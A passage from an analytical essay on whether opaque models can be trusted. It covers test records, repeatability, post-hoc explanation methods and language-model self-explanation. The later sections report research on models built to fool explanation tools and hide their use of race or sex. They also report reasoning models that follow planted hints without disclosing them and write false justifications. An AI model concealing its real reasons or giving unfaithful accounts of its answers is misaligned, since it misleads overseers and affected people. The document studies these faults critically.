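The scores can differ this much because an AUC depends on which pairs of patients it compares. In the combined test, nearly three-quarters of the pairs matched a Mount Sinai patient who had pneumonia with an NIH patient who did not. A model could rank all these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

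To test whether networks used this shortcut, Zech and colleagues assembled training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each site. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied how the cases were divided between the two sites.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

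The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on X-rays from the same hospitals and the worse they did on X-rays from Indiana. The pattern was the same but weaker when the NIH had most of the pneumonia cases. At the most uneven of those splits, the AUC was 0.849 at the same hospitals and 0.683 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia.

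Better testing exposed this fault. Post-hoc explanations helped later, when the researchers trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an output, showed that the network was using the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to indicate left or right. Covering the markers would not have solved the problem, because most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

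In another case, explanations played a larger part. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays. Heatmaps highlighted markers and image edges as well as the lungs. The researchers then swapped markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The heatmaps suggested what to test, but the researchers needed knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from to see that the markers were a bad reason for the output.

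Oh and Jin also describe a fault that ordinary testing would miss. If sick patients lie differently from healthy ones at every hospital that can supply images, a model that detects posture and a model that detects disease would give identical predictions on all the available data, so no test score could distinguish them. Researchers would have to create a case where posture and disease don't match, for example by editing signs of disease into an image without changing the posture, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. An explanation could help by giving them a reason to investigate posture.

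Oh and Jin argue that even perfect reliability and a perfectly faithful explanation do not establish that a model reaches its answers in the way the world produces the outcomes. A reliable model's outputs match what happens, and a faithful explanation matches the model, but two very different mechanisms can give the same results. Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions. But a scientist who wants to learn how a disease works can get only a hypothesis from the explanation, and needs other evidence to support it.

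An applicant who is refused a loan could learn from a faithful explanation that her short credit history lowered her estimated chance of repaying, and she might need nothing more to challenge the refusal. The explanation would not show that having a short history makes people less likely to repay.

### What a good record promises one person

A test record describes a group, and it may barely reflect how an individual differs from that group. Suppose a model gave 1,000 past applicants a chance of repaying near 0.40, but ten of them had a stranger's default in their files by mistake and a real chance of 0.70. On average, 403 of the 1,000 would repay if given loans, instead of 400. No reasonable test would flag that difference, yet the ten would have been refused because of a mistake. The espresso machine's customer finds out when a cup is bad, but an applicant who is refused never gets the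 chance to show that she would have repaid. A lender that refuses everyone below 0.50 eventually has no recent evidence about people like her.

A system that is reliable in one place may also not be reliable in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and Durán reports that only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgement of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark, despite its success in the United States. The disagreement does not prove that the system was wrong, but it means that its American record was not enough to show that it was reliable in those countries.

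A model's tested performance may not hold even within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a Covid-19 X-ray model on two groups of patients from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 for the group from February 2020 to February 2021, which had also supplied the training data, but 0.67 for a group whose X-rays extended to January 2022.

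Monitoring a model after its release can catch some of these changes. In a Mint column, a technology lawyer proposes that regulators stop requiring explanations and instead set limits that an AI system must never cross, with continuous checks and human intervention if it does. This suits the column's example of an automated trader, whose excessive risks would show up quickly. Errors in lending take longer to appear. If a recession makes a lender's estimates too optimistic, the lender finds out only as borrowers default. If the estimates for some group become too pessimistic, it may never find out, because it will have refused the people whose repayments would have revealed the error.

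## The view that an assessment must be repeatable before it is trusted

A test record describes a model's past outputs, and an explanation describes one output for one person. Both lose much of their value if the model would have given that person a different answer a minute later. Some people therefore want to begin with premise 2 of the standard objection, that the model has one stable output for each case. They want to see the same case get the same result again before anyone argues about reasons or accuracy. Repeatability is a weaker requirement than an explanation, and anyone who can run the system twice can check it. But people mean several different things by "the same result".

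### Determinism, repeatability and validity

Suppose a university uses a language model to mark essays out of 100. Its marks might have any of these properties without the others.

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same input and configuration always produce exactly the same output | The essay gets 60 every time, with a comment that is identical down to the commas |
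| Repeatability | Results agree when the same system handles the same case again | The essay gets 60, then 61 when a lecturer resubmits it a few minutes later |
| Reproducibility | Results agree when another party, machine or day obtains them from the same materials | Another university runs the model on its own computers and gets about 60 |
| Robustness to rewording | Results agree when the request changes in wording but not in meaning | The mark stays near 60 when the instruction says "grade" instead of "mark" |
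| Validity | The assessment measures what it is meant to measure | The 60 reflects the quality of the argument, not the length of the essay |

Determinism is all or nothing, whereas repeatability and reproducibility come in degrees. In its 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes studies that measure the same patient several times. These studies test repeatability when the operator and device stay the same, and reproducibility when they change. The FDA accepts that such studies aren't possible for some devices, for instance because repeated doses of radiation would harm the patient.

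A deterministic system can still be sensitive to wording, because a reworded request is a different input. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan". The paper also measures consistency separately from success. If a system succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This gives a score of 0 to a system that succeeds half the time and the maximum score of 1 to a system that always fails.

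Researchers who study marking often use "reliability" to mean repeatability, whereas Durán and Formanek used it to mean that results are mostly correct. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) write in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* that a model can be reliable in the first sense and still be consistently wrong.

### Checking a result and noticing a change

Manufacturers of medical devices have to show that their documents meet each regulatory requirement. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) considers using a language model to prepare a first assessment for an expert to check, with a label, a reason and quoted evidence. One requirement for blood glucose meters was that a study include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each. Suzuki sent a commercial model the same documents and question five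 times in one day. The answer was "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

Suppose the company had filed the "Satisfied" answer, and an auditor reran the request and got "Not satisfied". The auditor could not tell whether somebody had altered the record, the system had changed, or the output had varied as usual. If the system were deterministic, a mismatch would prove that the record or the system had changed.

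This argument is about where a result came from. An auditor can often check whether a result is right without rerunning anything, in this case by reading the quoted passages and counting the meters. Suzuki, whose employer sells a deterministic system for this work, accepts that stored outputs preserve what the expert saw, but points out that they cannot show whether the approved system still produces them.

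Repeatability also matters when a supplier updates a model. Suppose a loan applicant's estimate varied between 0.45 and 0.55 from run to run before an update, and a single run afterwards gives 0.48. She is refused because she falls below the lender's threshold of 0.50, but nobody can tell whether the update caused the refusal. The lender could run many files many times to find out whether the update lowered estimates on average, but it still could not list the applicants whose single recorded result would have been different without the update.

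Suzuki built a deterministic system around a model whose weights are public and ran it on 776 assessments. Repeat runs gave identical outputs, including on another day and on another machine with the same type of processor. A different type of processor changed 34 of the 776 labels. Because the system was deterministic, Suzuki could identify each changed label and the stage at which the difference arose. The comparison shows that repeatability on one type of processor does not guarantee the same results on another, but it does not show which label was right in any of the 34 cases.

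The remaining argument is about fairness. If a lender approves one of two applicants with identical files and refuses the other, it cannot give the refused applicant a reason for the difference. Determinism prevents this, but people's files are rarely identical. A deterministic model, like the lender's point score, could consistently treat debts of $10,000 and $10,001 differently. Treating like cases alike therefore also requires a sensible view of which differences matter, which is a question of validity.

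### What the rules for medical devices require

Regulators made related demands of ordinary software long before language models existed. The American rule on electronic records, in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires companies to validate their systems for "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance". Companies must also keep time-stamped audit trails whose new entries do not obscure old ones, protect records throughout the required retention period, and control revisions to the system's documentation.

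Device manufacturers must validate the software they use in production or quality management for its intended use. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) applies this requirement to AI tools and recommends keeping software in a "validated state" throughout its life. How much testing a company should do depends on the risk to patients if the software fails.

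Suzuki acknowledges that none of these rules requires identical outputs. The closest example Suzuki reports is a draft European annex on the manufacture of medicines, which covers only models with deterministic output and excludes language models from critical uses. Its drafters have since discussed admitting generative models. The existing rules support consistent performance and traceable changes, and determinism is one way to provide them.

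The setting that made Suzuki's model deterministic lengthened one test run by 18%, a fairly modest slowdown. Hardware is a harder problem. European law requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years, or fifteen for implants, and the type of processor a model ran on may not stay available that long, so an auditor may eventually have only the stored outputs.

### The Houston teachers

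In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, an American court considered a case in which teachers could not reproduce their own scores. Between 2011 and 2015 the district rated teachers with EVAAS, a proprietary statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average. The district then sorted teachers into five bands by the ratio of this difference to its statistical uncertainty, placing those with ratios below −2 in the lowest band.

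According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the school district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in 2012 it made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract. The school district maintained that it dismissed nobody on these scores alone, but it had sent some teachers termination letters that cited them.

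SAS kept its code secret from the teachers and the district. The district never audited the scores and conceded that teachers could not replicate their own. The teachers' expert also failed to replicate them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would. Even if somebody found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

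The union and nine teachers sued. The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. The judge agreed with the teachers that they too were entitled to test the evidence against them. The district objected that the Constitution did not require replication "down to the last decimal point". The judge answered that an error of one hundredth of a point could put a teacher in a different band.

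The teachers' expert had observed that scores of −2.01 and −1.99 were not meaningfully different, although they led to different ratings. This supports the judge's point about small errors, but it also shows the limits of replication. A teacher who replicated her score of −2.01 would have confirmed the calculation but still been rated lower than a colleague who scored −1.99.

On 4 May 2017 the court let the teachers' claim of procedural due process go to trial. Procedural due process is the constitutional guarantee of a fair chance to respond before the state takes away something such as a job. The judge wrote that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the proper remedy for a policy that depended on them was to overturn the policy. The district won on every other claim. The teachers had argued that the scores had no rational connection to effective teaching, but the court held that the Constitution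 lets governments use "blunt tools". The court thus separated the question of whether the scores were calculated correctly, which could go to trial, from the question of whether they were valid, which could not.

The case settled before trial, so no court made a final finding that the district had violated the teachers' rights. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district agreed in October to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop dismissing teachers based on "unverifiable" scores. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to the AFT union's press release, *Federal Suit Settlement*, the restriction on dismissals applies as long as teachers cannot independently test or challenge their scores.

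Nothing in the opinion suggests that EVAAS gave different scores when SAS ran it again on the same data. The teachers complained about secrecy, which a deterministic program would not have fixed. The case therefore supports requiring that the people affected by a score be able to reproduce it, which is a stronger demand than requiring the system's owner to get the same result twice.

### A consistent marker and an accurate one

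One objection to putting repeatability first is that a system can repeat its mistakes. AlGhamdi (2026) makes this point about exam marking in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, and treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient for valid marks.

Repeatability may not be a good guide to which model marks best. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three language models mark 996 short science answers three times each. DeepSeek repeated its marks exactly about twice as often as GPT did. But GPT, the least repeatable of the three, was slightly better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.909 against 0.900. The difference is small, but it gives no reason to choose the more repeatable model for its accuracy.

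A simple example shows why the two can diverge. Suppose the right mark for an essay is 60. Marker A always gives it 52. Marker B's marks average 60 but vary, with a standard deviation of 6. A common measure of error is the average squared distance from the right mark, which has two parts:

expected squared error = (average mark − right mark)² + (standard deviation)²

If B marks the essay nine times independently and the university takes the mean, the standard deviation of that mean falls to 6 / √9 = 2.

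| Method | Average mark | Standard deviation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker A | 52 | 0 | 8² + 0² = 64 |
| Marker B, one run | 60 | 6 | 0² + 6² = 36 |
| Marker B, mean of nine runs | 60 | 2 | 0² + 2² = 4 |

A is perfectly repeatable and has the largest error. If the pass mark is 55, A fails this essay every time. A single run of B would fail it about 20% of the time, assuming its marks follow a bell curve, and the mean of nine runs would fail it less than 1% of the time.

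A defender of repeatability can reply that a constant error is easier to correct. If A marks every essay 8 too low, the university can correct the marks by adding 8 to each. To do this, it must know the right marks for a sample of essays, and the error must be the same for every essay. If A undervalues only unconventional essays, adding 8 to everyone's mark would make the other marks too high. B's advantage also depends on assumptions, because averaging reduces only errors that differ between runs. If B's marks for an essay averaged 52, averaging nine runs would bring the result closer to 52, whatever the right mark was.

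The university might try to make B repeatable by fixing its random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. If nothing else varied, B would then give the same mark each time, but that mark would still be a single draw from the same spread. If the seed produced 51, B would return 51 on every run, with a squared error of 81. The expected squared error over many possible seeds would still be 36. Running B nine times with one seed would produce nine copies of the same mark, which a lecturer might take for strong evidence.

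Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness" and show how it can mislead researchers. They asked three language models to pick the best of five answers to each question in a set, and repeated this 100 times, changing only the seed. A measure of agreement among the three models ranged from 0.167 to 1. Half of the results lay between 0.395 and 0.469, so most seeds gave similar results. But a researcher who had fixed an unlucky seed could have reported near-total disagreement or perfect agreement, and a colleague who reran the study with that seed would have got the same result.

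### Variation as information

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, go further and argue that making language models deterministic does harm. A language model calculates probabilities for many possible continuations of a text, and they regard those probabilities as its real output. Suppose a lender's model gives "refuse" a probability of 51% and "approve" 49%. Software that always picks the likelier answer would refuse the applicant every time, whereas repeated sampling would show the lender that the model was almost evenly split. They make a similar argument about safety tests, where a single deterministic run may miss a dangerous answer that appears only rarely.

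They defend variation that comes from deliberate sampling, but not variation that comes from accidental differences in how computers carry out the arithmetic. They accept that identical outputs are valuable for debugging and some audits. For general use, they prefer a stable distribution of answers, so that a model that approves an application in 49% of runs this week approves it in about 49% next week. This is also a form of repeatability, but it applies to the distribution rather than to each answer.

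Suzuki replies that a stable distribution is enough for questions about a population, but that a recorded judgement is a decision about one case, based on one assessment. An applicant is either approved or refused, and the fact that the model approves her in 49% of runs does not settle which it should be. A narrow spread can also be falsely reassuring, since Marker A's nine marks would agree perfectly and all be 8 too low.

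The two sides are more compatible than the title *Stochastic CHAOS* suggests. A university could run marker B with nine different seeds, record the seeds, and use the mean mark. If nothing else varied, an auditor could reproduce all nine marks exactly by using the same seeds. The university would still have the smaller error that comes from averaging, along with evidence of how much the marks varied. It could then send an essay to a human marker whenever the nine marks fell on both sides of the pass mark.

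## Whether after-the-fact explanations are true of the model

Even if a lender's model gives an applicant the same estimate every time, the lender can still give her a false explanation of it. Post-hoc methods produce something that looks like an explanation whether or not it is faithful to what the model did. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers found several ways popular methods can go wrong. Newer studies have tried to measure how often they do, but researchers disagree about what a faithful explanation must get right.

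### Scrambling the network

An edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a neural network, produces pictures very similar to the heatmaps used to explain an image classifier's answers. A heatmap that traces the outline of a bird can therefore look convincing even if it doesn't depend on the classifier's network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the network at all in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

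"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of heatmaps used to explain a network's outputs. One replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. The other shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Both procedures leave a network without useful information about the pictures, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

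Heatmaps made from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed a lot when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces an output back through the network, gave almost the same heatmaps even when every weight was random, so an engineer could not have used them to find a fault in the network.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that integrated gradients passes the test if the comparison of heatmaps keeps the signs of the shares and fails if it ignores them. The signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, stopped correlating with the original signs almost immediately, but the bird stayed visible after several layers had become random.

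Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures and passed. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method always ignores the model. Passing it proves even less about whether the method is accurate, because a heatmap can change completely when somebody scrambles the weights and still have been wrong about the original network.

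### Hiding a model's reasons

LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of a case, many of which look unlike any real case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a dishonest company could exploit this. They built models that decided real cases purely by race or sex but followed a harmless rule on inputs that looked artificial. The explanations mostly described the harmless rule.

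On records of defendants from Broward County, LIME ranked an irrelevant, made-up feature as the most important one for every defendant in the test. A similar model kept race from ranking first in SHAP's explanations for 84% of defendants. That share fell to 67% when the harmless rule used two features instead of one.

An auditor with the real decisions could have caught these models by comparing outcomes between groups, since race or sex alone determined the decisions. Using both LIME and SHAP would also have helped, because the models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. A regulator who sees only the explanations is easier to mislead. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that post-hoc explanations can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. That seems right for methods of this kind even if the lender is honest, since a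 model built in good faith may also behave oddly on files unlike those it was trained on.

### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used after-the-fact explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods give conflicting explanations. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

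Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four data sets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they took the 11 words that each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of those words in the same position. On another data set, of defendants' records, the methods agreed more about which five facts mattered most. But each record contained only seven facts, so any two lists of five had to share at least three.

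Agreement between methods also depended on the units they ranked. On photographs, LIME's and SHAP's rankings of image patches had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and a related method, SmoothGrad, ranked individual pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

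Defenders of these methods reply that the methods answer different questions. For example, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while integrated gradients divides up the whole difference from a baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which explanation is correct usually makes little sense until people have settled choices such as the baseline. They want researchers to report these choices with every result. This is a good reply to the claim that disagreement between explanations proves one of them wrong, but it is less help to a refused applicant, who receives one notice and doesn't know which question it answers.

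Some disagreement between explanations is noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's results for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's when the researchers reran each method. *XALIGN* (2026) recommends treating agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique. This is a sensible way to spot suspicious cases, but methods that rely on the same assumption can agree and still be wrong.

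Retraining the model may also change the explanation. If two facts carry similar information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, a model may rely on either one, depending on its random seed. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such facts by importance can match each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

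However, they accept that SHAP computes the correct Shapley values for each model. The applicant's notice could therefore be true of the model the lender used to refuse her, even though training the model with another seed would have produced a different main reason.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise her estimate. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods cannot be relied on to answer this, even without deception or noise. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy two conditions:

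- Completeness, another name for SHAP's local accuracy: the shares add up to the gap between the output and the comparison group's average.
- Linearity: if a model simply adds up a separate curve for each fact, each fact's share depends only on its own curve.

Integrated gradients and the interventional version of SHAP satisfy both. The theorem also assumes that the fact can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and that some of the comparison group have values outside the range of changes she is considering. Its other assumption is that the possible models are varied enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way within that range and follow straight lines outside it. Moderately sized neural networks meet this requirement.

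Under these assumptions, for any share and any behaviour near the applicant's value, there is a possible model that has both. Suppose somebody uses the share alone to decide whether the estimate rises or falls with income. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising a rising estimate, and specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so it does just as well.

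The reason is easiest to see in a model that uses only one fact. That fact's share has to be the whole difference between the output and the comparison group's average, so it depends on the model's outputs for other people. Suppose the model is f(x) = x² − x and x is 1 in the case being explained, so the output is 0. Half the comparison group has x = −0.8 and the other half has x = 0.8. Their outputs are 1.44 and −0.16, which average 0.64, so the share of x is −0.64. Raising x to 1.1 increases the output to 0.11, though a reader might conclude from the negative share that increasing x would lower it.

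Suppose another model is identical except near x = −0.8, where its output is −1. The average becomes −0.58 and the share becomes +0.58, although the two models give the same outputs near the case being explained.

A share of zero can mislead too. In the earlier example of the applicant with three credit cards, the estimates for one to five cards average exactly 0.40, which is her own estimate. If the model used nothing else and equal numbers of people held each number of cards, her cards would get a share of zero, even though one more card would lower her estimate by 0.04.

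The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and checked the explanations against what happened when they varied one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets. No method did well on images, but that test was severe because it varied single pixels.

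The theorem does not imply that the shares are miscalculated, and a lender can still use them to divide up the gap between an applicant's score and the average score. SHAP has both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to summarise the theorem as showing that the two cannot coexist. For linear models, the shares also correctly show how the output would change if the inputs did, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes in any smooth model.

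Anyone who can run the model can test directly whether it responds to a particular feature. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would usually be enough to detect whether a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. Testing the effect of a loan applicant's income alone would take far fewer runs, because the lender could try a range of incomes and leave the rest of her file unchanged.

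### Three answers to the same test

Researchers usually can't measure faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the correct one, because someone who could read the model's reasons would not need a post-hoc method. Instead, they often delete the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. But a loan file without an income, or a sentence with half its words missing, may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is strange rather than because the deleted parts mattered.

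Some researchers delete the facts from the inputs and retrain the model, so that the altered inputs resemble its training data, but this tests a different model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes testing faithfulness only with alterations the model has been trained to handle. This is practical for someone designing a new model, but it would rule out many tests of the black boxes that lenders already use.

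Even if the inputs were unproblematic, there would be several things to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight published criteria and gives an example in which three of them rate different explanations as best. In the example, a model gives a score of 20 to a case with four facts. Deleting the facts one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each assign numbers to the facts, and the table labels each explanation by the two facts it ranks highest.

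| Top two facts | Squared error in predicting the effect of each deletion (lower is better) | Fall in score when only those two remain (lower is better) | Fall in score without those two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation that ranks facts 1 and 2 highest perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any one fact, yet those two facts produce almost none of the score on their own. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because people must decide what an explanation claims about the model before they can test it, and that depends on how the explanation will be used.

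They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for American credit refusal notices. The procedure uses Shapley values to compare the applicant with an approved profile and reports the factors with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

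Changing either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole 4, which is more than the applicant would gain by changing either of the stated reasons. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, the notice would give her no reason to check it. But ranking factors by what each would change on its own can also leave out factors that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two facts is bad, and both are, correcting only one makes no difference, so neither would appear.

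American law does not specify which of these rankings identifies the principal reasons, but Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of the notice supports comparing applicants with someone close to the approval threshold rather than someone who passed easily.

### Tests with known answers

Defenders of post-hoc methods can avoid some of these difficulties by generating data from a rule they know. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) created tasks with 20 facts, of which only five or six mattered, and trained a neural network on each task. The table compares the explanations with the rules that generated the data. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method put the facts in the correct order.

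| Method | Rank correlation, linear rule | Credit given to irrelevant facts | Rank correlation, rule with interactions | Credit given to irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.70 | 17% | 0.23 | 63% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 16% | 0.47 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 25% | 0.43 | 53% |

LIME's straight-line approximation works fairly well when the rule is linear but poorly when facts matter only in combination. Katakam's own method, which filters out weak patterns in the gradients, had the highest rank correlation on every task.

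These figures probably overstate how unfaithful the explanations are, because they compare the explanations with the rule that generated the data, not with the trained network. On the task with interactions, the network matched the labels of all its training cases, including the randomly altered labels, but only 84% of new ones. It may have used irrelevant facts to memorise the altered labels, and an explanation that credited those facts would then be partly right. A fairer test would use a model whose formula the researchers had written themselves.

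Katakam used 30,000 real credit card records to compare the methods, replacing the facts that each one ranked highest overall with their averages and then retraining the network. The results were almost the same for each method. This suggests that the methods can rank similar facts as important across many customers, but it does not test the explanation given to any one customer.

Other recent results also vary with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored explanations of many equally good models on a scale where random explanations get about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models of Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 for models of wine quality, which used 11 correlated chemical measurements. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 internal features of a language model by adjusting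 each one. The SHAP values moderately predicted the size of the effects (a correlation of about 0.26) but not their direction. A lender therefore cannot assume that a method is faithful to the lender's model just because it did well on another.

For decision trees and forests, one version of SHAP calculates the shares from the structure of the trees instead of estimating them from a sample. This removes the sampling error, which matters in lending because tree models are common there. But exact shares are no better than estimated ones for predicting what would happen if an applicant's income rose.

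### Leads and reasons

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defends explanations more modestly, as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. If LIME indicates that a classifier relies on the word "Posting", an engineer can spend an hour deleting the word from some messages to see whether the answers change, so a wrong explanation wastes only that hour.

A refused applicant cannot check her notice this way because she does not have the model, but the lender does and could test the reasons before sending them. It could replace each fact in her file with the value from someone who was just approved, first alone and then together with other facts, and record the new estimate each time. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, this test would have shown that the credit-use figure was worth checking, although the Shapley ranking left it out.

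## Whether a language model can say why it gave an answer

If a lender uses a language model to assess applications, a refused applicant can ask the model why it recommended refusing her, and it will reply in fluent English. The reply may not be faithful to how the model reached its recommendation, even though it seems to meet the critics' demand for reasons without a separate procedure such as SHAP. MYCIN's replies came from a record of the rules it had tried, but a language model keeps no such record. It produces an explanation as it does any other text, by calculating which words are likely to come next.

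### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model generates text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything written so far, so the reasoning can help cause the answer. An explanation requested afterwards can't have caused the answer, because the answer already existed.

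Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is faithful if the answer depends on the stated steps and the steps don't omit anything else that determined it. An explanation written afterwards is faithful only if it matches the calculation that produced the answer. To give one, the model would need some access to that calculation or would have to guess it correctly.

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written steps by changing those steps. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model probably needs the steps for a long calculation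 but may not need them to recommend refusing a loan.

### Planting a hint

Finding what the reasoning omits requires a different experiment. Suppose a model recommends approving an application. The lender then adds a note in which a branch manager says he would refuse it, and runs the model again. The model now recommends refusal, and its reasoning covers only the applicant's debts. Those debts were in the file both times, so they cannot explain the change.

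Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading features to questions, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that these changed models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models learned to follow the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the models often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers instead.

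Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The table leaves out a sixth kind of hint, which only reordered the choices.

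| Hint | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The overall figure was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models most often disclosed the hints that looked like cheating. This is a little worrying for lending, because a real loan file is more likely to contain a colleague's opinion or an earlier decision than an improperly obtained answer.

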